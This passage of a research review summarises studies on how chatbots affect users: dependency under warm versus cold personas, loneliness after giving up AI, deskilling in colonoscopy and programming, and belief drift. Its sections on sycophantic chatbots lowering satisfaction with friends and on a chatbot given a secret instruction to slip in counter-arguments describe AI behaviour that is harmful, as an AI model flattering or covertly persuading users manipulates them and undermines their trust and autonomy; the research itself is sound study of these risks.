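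Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by whether they came to like and want the chatbot more or less. About 45% liked and wanted it more, 18% liked and wanted it less, 14% liked it more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers treat this last pattern as a possible sign of dependency.

To compare the warm and cold versions, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It gives the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

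number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm was 23, so the risk was 4.3 percentage points (1/23) higher with a warm version. The paper's other figures imply that about 25% of people would show this pattern with a warm version and 21% with a cold one. Among a million users, that is about 250,000 people compared with 210,000, a difference of roughly 43,000. When people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, the number needed to harm was 11, or about 91,000 extra people in a million.

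These figures sort people only by the direction of their change, not its size, so someone whose sadness rose from 30 to 33 while their enjoyment slipped from 70 to 69 would qualify. They are therefore not counts of addiction. The general rise in sadness in the last week also made people more likely to be counted. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the figures can't show how many more people develop the pattern than would without one.

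The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time if warmth had no effect. A conventional 95% range for the difference would therefore run from about zero to twice the estimate, or from almost nobody to about 87,000 people per million users.

### No measurable change in mental health

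Harmful dependence might be expected to worsen people's mental health. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. They detected no difference between the effects of the warm and cold versions on either score. For emotional health, the difference was 0.00 SD (95% range −0.05 to 0.05).

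This null result is fairly informative. If the true effect were at the edge of that range, 0.05 SD after 28 days, and people recovered 2% of it each day, it would level off at only about 0.12 SD. Larger harm could still emerge later through a threshold or feedback loop, or be concentrated in a few people.

The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy. But they were no worse off than the single-session group, and the gap arose because the policy debaters had improved. Talking to a chatbot about one's problems may therefore have been more a missed opportunity than a harm, although the researchers again had not formed the two groups in this comparison at random.

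The warm versions improved people's mood right after each conversation by about 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than the cold ones did. This advantage shrank over the month and did not extend to people's general well-being.

### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Two trials from 2026 help separate the effect of a chatbot's manner on friendships from the effect of spending time with it instead of with friends. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's flattery and kept the number of conversations the same.

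Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

People who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale (an effect size of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so the difference was in how they experienced that time.

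Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people had begun to measure their friends against the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the flattering group the gap was 0.13 points. In a statistical model, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign how well understood people felt, so another difference between individuals could explain the link.

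Flattery also changed where people would go for advice. By the end, participants were almost as inclined to consult the flattering chatbot as their close friends and family, a difference of 0.19 SD from the neutral group. This shift appeared early and then stayed about the same, with little sign of accumulation. It looks like an immediate reaction that lasts as long as the flattery does.

Some of the effect appeared after a single flattering conversation in a separate experiment with 592 people. Participants expected that getting a friend or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort (0.18 SD), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. If people act on that feeling, they will have fewer conversations with friends, but the three-week trial found no sign that they did.

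Another reason for caution about the drop in satisfaction is that satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. Also, the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last questionnaires, so the weekly answers can't show whether the flattering chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. The flattering chatbot had no effect on general emotional well-being compared with the others. People with weaker social ties didn't react more strongly on the main outcomes, which is some evidence against the idea that flattery mainly affects isolated people.

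In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they didn't rate its advice as more useful. A developer that lets users pick a personality may therefore expose many of them to more flattery.

### Two weeks without AI

To study the effect of having a chatbot at all, researchers need people who don't have one, and such people are getting harder to find. A deactivation experiment instead pays a random selection of existing users to stop using theirs for a while. Economists have used the same design to study Facebook and Instagram.

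For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. Giving both groups a similar task should reduce differences in what people expected to happen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

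The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt they had more social support. The difference in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Their working hours, emotional state and broader psychological well-being didn't change noticeably.

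More than four in five of these participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. If that explains the result, an assistant can make people lonelier even when they don't use it for company, because it answers ordinary questions well enough that they ask other people less. However, 42% of those who described their two weeks without AI reported little or no change in their social lives.

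This finding is compatible with the flattery trial, where time spent with others did not change. All the chatbot users in that trial had the same number of sessions, so any reduction in contact with other people should have been similar in every group. Together, the two trials suggest that having an assistant reduces contact with other people and that a flattering one makes that contact less satisfying.

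Loneliness fell more among people who had had their ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall did not depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. That would be evidence of a slow harm. But nobody assigned people to open an account early, and early adopters may differ from later ones in age, work or personality. And if the harm builds up with use, it is odd that people who used ChatGPT for hours a day gained no more from stopping than people who used it for 20 minutes.

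Dropout is a bigger concern here than in the other trials because it differed between groups. In the two-week group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the control group, perhaps because people who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn less than $6. If the people who left the control group were the ones whose loneliness was improving, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group, and giving up AI would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

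By a rough calculation, about 13.5% more of the control group's potential completers would have had to stay for the two groups to have equal completion rates. To produce a false difference of 0.10 SD, those missing people would need to have improved by about 0.64 SD more than their group's average. That is very unlikely, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although it could have exaggerated it.

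The effect of expectations is harder to rule out. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or fourteen, and people who make an effort to give something up may expect to feel better. Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. If using AI made people lonely, the gap should have begun to close. The two-week group reported using AI less than the control group, but the account records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. The two-week group may have kept a new habit of asking people for help, or still believed that the break had done them good.

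The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most dependent users. They could have gained more from stopping or found it much more unpleasant.

### Which came first

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks. Two research teams followed people for about a year, but didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot. Such studies must account for reverse causation. Chatbot users may be lonelier than other people because lonely people turn to chatbots.

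In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed the same people repeatedly to try to tell whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took part in at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. If loneliness leads to chatbot use, people who become lonelier should use chatbots more in the next survey. If use leads to loneliness, the increase in use should come first.

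People who reported more emotional isolation on a single question later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

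A single question may be more sensitive to short-term changes, or it may just be noisier. The order of events doesn't prove that chatbot use makes people feel cut off, because a third factor, such as a slowly worsening depression, could first lead someone to a chatbot and later make them feel cut off. The researchers accounted for major life events such as break-ups and moves, but couldn't measure everything. They describe their analysis as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

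The average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly over the year. Any feedback loop between loneliness and use was therefore too weak to cause a general increase in use, although a few people could have used chatbots more while others lost interest.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, a companionship product, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they were also more likely to be using them for companionship and telling them personal things. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

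Heavy initial use did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, after controlling for initial well-being. However, heavy early users were more likely to be heavy users at follow-up, and heavy users at follow-up had lower well-being. This indirect association was small. In the model, initial use 1 SD above average was associated with well-being about 0.03 SD lower through this route. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link between use and well-being.

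Reverse causation is a serious concern because the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. People who had become unhappy during the year may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the chatbot, which would produce much the same results. With only two surveys, nobody can tell which change came first.

So does dropout, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, so they weren't necessarily avoiding the survey. But at the start, the people who returned had used the chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being than those who didn't. The odds of returning fell by more than a third for each additional standard deviation of initial use.

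The missing heavy users could bias the result in either direction. The study underestimates the harm if they left because they were doing badly, and overestimates it if they left because they were busy and content. Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which uses each person's answers to the first survey to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction can't account for anything that happened to people after that survey.

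### Trials that found no effect

Two randomised trials found no average effect on relationships or loneliness, but they might have missed one for different reasons. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. None of these variations had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The sample was large, but everyone had a chatbot, so the trial compared styles of chatbot and did not compare using a chatbot with not using one.

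Heavier voluntary use was weakly associated with worse outcomes, which reverse causation could also explain. Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group of non-users, so there is no way to know whether ChatGPT caused either change.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The chatbot group felt a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

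This trial was too small to detect the effects that larger ones have found. A trial needs about 16/e² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of e standard deviations (SD). About 78 people in each group completed this one, so it had that chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD, more than twice the size of the drop in satisfaction that flattery produced. Its null result means that three weeks of light use is unlikely to cause a large harm, but a small one is still quite possible.

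The follow-up a month later is better evidence against rapid dependence. Only 22% of the people who had chatted with Replika continued after the trial, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. Evidently, most people who are told to talk to a companion chatbot every day don't become dependent on it in three weeks. The result is less informative about people who seek out such an app, because they presumably want something from it that these participants did not.

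Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 149 people either used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversations or carried on as normal. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Attachment can evidently grow without dependence, so it matters how each study defines the two terms.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

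In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that applied this stricter definition to research on robots and chatbots. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distress when they are apart. Use is problematic, rather than just frequent, when the person loses control over it, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite real harm.

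The reviewers examined 12 original studies and concluded that none had established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People did form bonds that mattered to them, though the intensity varied widely. The reviewers had lost the records of their literature search and had to reconstruct their selection, and they don't present the 12 studies as a complete set. The review also covers only work from 2010 to 2025, which leaves out the newest trials.

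Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), shows that studies are hard to compare because some researchers apply the official psychiatric criteria for behavioural addictions to AI, while others adapt definitions from research on gaming or social media. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't overturn this conclusion. Separation distress is only one of the four signs of attachment, and a question about feeling sad on a Friday measures a mild form of it. The trial did not show that anyone had lost control of their use, which would have been difficult to show because the researchers fixed the number of sessions. It supports dependence only in the weaker sense of a desire that outlasts enjoyment, and the rise in the last week leaves some doubt even about that.

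### Whether the effects grow with time

Several of the studies measured the same thing often enough to show whether it was still changing.

| Finding | Length of study | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations end (Kirk and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Rises, mostly in the last week |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend and not a tool (Kirk and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Present after one week, then steady |
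| Feeling understood by the chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Falls, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 3 weeks | Rises, faster with a flattering chatbot |
| Willingness to ask a flattering chatbot for advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 3 weeks | Appears early, then steady |
| Extra social contact after giving up AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 weeks | Grows throughout |
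| Average use of chatbots for social purposes (Folk and Dunn) | 12 months | No clear change |

The two trials may disagree about feeling understood because they used different models. GPT-4o was better at conversation than the version of Llama that Kirk and colleagues used, so people may have tired of it less quickly. The topics also differed, since half of the participants with Llama were debating government policy. Both trials were good, but they found opposite patterns, so neither pattern can yet be assumed to hold for chatbots in general.

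The randomised evidence as a whole suggests that, within a few weeks, a chatbot's manner can change how attached people feel to it and how satisfied they are with other people, and that giving up AI can make regular users slightly less lonely. The effects on loneliness and satisfaction are about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. General emotional well-being did not change detectably in the three largest trials that measured it, and the year-long studies are compatible with either a small harm or none.

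Whether these effects would keep growing is mostly unknown. Suppose a flattering chatbot has lowered someone's satisfaction with their friends by 0.20 SD after three weeks. The effect has already reached its limit if people recover half of it each day, but it will approach 0.58 SD if they recover only 2% a day. The early, steady shift in advice-seeking suggests fast recovery, while the widening gap in social contact among people who gave up AI suggests a slower process. Neither trial ran long enough to show where the effects would level off.

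## Evidence on loss of skill

Skill is easier to measure than loneliness or attachment, because researchers can take the assistant away and test people without it. The work people do with an assistant shows only their combined ability, which may improve while the people's own ability declines.

Studies have found three effects. People may lose a skill they once had, which is called deskilling. They may never acquire a skill, because the assistant does the work they would have learned from. Or they may still have the ability but give up sooner when they work alone.

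### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task with the tool, and unaided performance is how well they do it without. Researchers often measure a tool's benefit by comparing the two over the same period:

apparent benefit = assisted performance − unaided performance

If people get worse at working alone, the apparent benefit of an AI tool grows even though the tool hasn't improved. Suppose a doctor finds a disease in 30% of patients alone and in 35% with the tool, a benefit of 5 points. After a year of relying on the tool, the doctor finds it in only 25% alone and still in 35% with the tool. The benefit now seems to be 10 points, but patients are getting the same result as a year earlier. Only a comparison with the doctor's original unaided performance would reveal the loss of skill.

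### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The AI in these studies is a video-analysis tool, not a chatbot, and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

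*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool ran only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the tool arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

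With the tool on, the rate was 25.3%. A comparison within the same three months would show a gain of 2.9 points with the tool, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such tools.

The fall has other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that busier or more tired doctors may miss more. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

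Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. They also had no comparison group of centres without AI, which could have shown whether detection fell everywhere that winter. The rate fell most at the centre that had started highest, as would be expected if its first few months had been unusually good.

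Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. This is plausible, since they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. They may have got used to waiting for the tool to mark a spot. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had such a tool. If the problem is inattention, it should end soon after the tool is removed, whereas a doctor who has lost a skill would need to relearn it.

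### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the loss lasts. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

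| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before it (95% range). In Poland, the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, so the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely. But the two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian doctors could have become worse at finding growths smaller than 5 mm without affecting their score.

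Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland lasted only while doctors were also using AI in other examinations. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this explanation. It followed one hospital for three years, during which doctors worked both with and without AI, and their detection rate without AI did not decline. However, ordinary improvement over that time might have concealed some loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group concludes that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle the question.

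In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result that needs testing and doesn't yet establish an effect. That seems fair, since Budzyń and two co-authors also describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

### A year in radiation oncology

Interviews and observation can show how a loss of skill might develop, but they can't measure its size. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 professionals at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

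Early on, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who works out how to deliver the radiation, went from drawing up three or four plans by hand to often stopping at one or two after seeing the software's suggestion. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." Ehsan and colleagues call such changes asymptomatic, because they caused no errors and did not affect the hospital's performance figures.

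After about six months, people began to describe definite losses. By month nine, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software, it took them longer than it used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this stage chronic harm. In a final stage, some people feared that their profession would be reduced to approving the software's decisions.

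This sequence resembles the threshold model, in which strain builds unseen until a reserve runs out. It is weaker evidence than the colonoscopy studies, because the researchers had not timed anyone's manual planning before the software arrived and had no comparison group. They also built the sequence partly from drawings that participants made in workshops about their changing relationship with the software. Combining many people's drawings into one story can make separate experiences look like a single progression. Still, the study helps identify what to measure, such as how many alternatives people consider before accepting a suggestion.

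### Never acquiring a skill

Some people use an AI assistant for work they have not yet learned to do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

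The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so they were beginners only with Trio. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and correcting errors), according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Participants without the assistant made more errors as they worked and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

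Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

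AI doesn't always seem to get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with an AI colonoscopy tool did better in their later examinations than those who had trained without one. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. The type of tool may also matter. A trainee who sees a box around a polyp still has to examine it and may learn what to look for, while a programmer can submit AI-written code without reading it.

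### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

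This comparison had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which left more of the weaker participants in the AI group.

In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. The AI group then solved 71% of problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap than in the first experiment (0.20 SD). The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the control group.

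The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that a few minutes of help can lower people's scores immediately afterwards, and weaker evidence that it makes them give up. Part of the drop is probably due to missed practice, since the control group had just worked through the earlier problems alone. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. Participants earned the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had less reason to keep trying than they would in an exam or a job.

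In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while people who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%. As with the programmers, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and asking for help becomes more tempting. If so, reliance would lead to more reliance, as in the feedback model. The experiments didn't test this, and they can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

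### Effects within one sitting

Some of these effects appeared within an hour, and others only after months of use.

| Study | What it examined | Use of AI before the unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Learning a new skill | Up to 35 minutes | Lower quiz scores |
| Liu and colleagues | Solving problems and giving up | 10 to 15 minutes | Lower scores, and more skipping in two of three experiments |
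| Budzyń and colleagues | Keeping an existing skill | About 3 months | Lower detection rate |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Keeping an existing skill after AI is removed | Several months | No significant change |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Keeping an existing skill | Up to 12 months | Some people reported working more slowly by hand |

A developer could run the short experiments before releasing a model. It would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD. Liu and colleagues paid $3.40 per person in their second experiment, so 800 people would cost about $2,700. Comparing a new model with the previous one would take more people, because the difference between two assistants is probably smaller than the difference between having one and having none. If the effect were half as large, the developer would need about 1,600 people per group, which is still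 affordable.

Such a test could show whether a model that offers hints leaves people better able to work alone than one that gives complete answers, but not what happens to their skills after a year. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The longer ones mostly track whether people trust and rely on the AI appropriately, and someone could do both while gradually losing the ability to decide without it.

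### The calculator objection

Losing a skill may not matter if a tool can reliably replace it. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and many drivers can't find their way across a city without satellite navigation, but most of them are better off with the tools. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They describe the change as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise one part of a task less and focus more on others. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

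A simple calculation supports the objection. Let A be the accuracy of the work when the tool functions, U the person's unaided accuracy, and q the share of cases in which the tool fails and the person takes over:

average accuracy = (1 − q)·A + q·U

Suppose someone is right 80% of the time alone. With a tool they are right 95% of the time, but after years of relying on it they are right only 60% of the time alone. Their average accuracy is still above 80% unless the tool fails in more than 43% of cases. If it fails in 1% of cases, the loss of skill lowers average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

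In their 2025 paper on overreliance, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues reply that language models are broader and less reliable than calculators, which do one narrow job almost without error. A language model can help with nearly any task that involves reading or writing, and its wrong answers may look just like its right ones. The formula depends on people noticing when the tool fails, because someone who doesn't notice will not take over, however skilled they are.

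As models improve, q falls and the argument from reliability weakens. It may weaken more slowly than q falls, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to check for one. The remaining errors may also be in the hardest cases, where a person who is out of practice is least able to help.

The argument from breadth gets stronger as assistants improve. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense, and so keeps practising those skills. A better assistant can make these decisions too. Someone who forgets long division can still judge a contract or a medical symptom, but someone who hands all of these tasks to one assistant may get worse at all of them at once. Liu and colleagues add that some simple skills are the basis for harder ones. For example, a student who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine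 can do both.

### When unaided skill still matters

An outage is the simplest case in which lost skill matters. One dosimetrist told Ehsan and colleagues that keeping up with the number of patients would be a struggle without the software. If one specialist is ill, a colleague can take over, but an outage affects everyone who relies on the system at once. How much skill people need to keep depends on how long an outage might last and whether the work can wait. A hospital has to treat patients that week, while an office can usually send its emails the next day.

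People also need skill to oversee an AI system. Shen and Tamkin worry that programmers who learn with AI will be less able to check AI-written code. Their participants lost most in debugging, which is the skill needed for that checking. In the radiation study, a physicist said the software's suggestions had all begun to look right, even when they weren't perfect.

Human oversight is useful only if people can improve on the system's answers. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors would have done better on those cases by accepting the model's answers. As models improve, there will be more tasks like this, and people will need a reason other than accuracy to preserve their skill at them, such as keeping a person responsible for the decision.

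The effect on novices is the hardest to dismiss, because experienced people learned their skills before they had AI. In the radiation study, experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the software, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, reports that most of them found learning through AI shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and overall system design.

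A shortage of skilled people could go unnoticed for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and provide little evidence of whether the next generation is acquiring them. A company's output could therefore rise every year while its experts approach retirement with nobody able to replace them. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

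Experts may need fairly little time without AI to maintain their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well people perform with and without it. One participant in the radiation study already made at least one plan a week by hand to stay in practice. Trainees need much more time without the tool because they are still learning the skill.

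## Evidence on belief drift

Researchers can test a skill by taking the assistant away, but this doesn't work for beliefs, because people keep their opinions after the chat ends. To find out whether a chatbot gradually changes beliefs, researchers have to compare people whose chatbots told them different things. In the most direct test so far, eight weeks of subtle persuasion hardly changed people's opinions, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that small influences add up.

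### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and invited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, once participants were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

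For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. If a conversation touched on jobs, taxes or money, the chatbot was supposed to add a sentence or two against the user's view, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

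The covert arguments moved opinions 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side the chatbot argued (95% range 0.00 to 0.07), which would take an average person from the 50th percentile of support to the 51st. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as far, which would take the same person to the 64th percentile. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

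Participants also answered one question about basic income in weekly surveys. The gap between the groups stayed between −0.02 and 0.02 SD in all seven surveys, with no clear upward trend. It should have widened if the effect of the covert arguments had been building up. The surveys would have detected an effect that grew to 0.1 SD, but they were not precise enough to distinguish a steady effect of 0.03 SD from one that started at zero and grew to 0.03 SD.

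### A small dose over a long time

The language models behind the chatbot could persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 participants, a single open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. The covert arguments had so little effect partly because people rarely encountered them.

Participants with the covert chatbot averaged about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of those conversations. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% never encountered it. The rest encountered it three to five times on average, depending on which side the chatbot was arguing.

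When the topic came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it. People had an average of 2.2 such conversations, which makes roughly 120 words per person over two months, about half the 212 words in the one open conversation.

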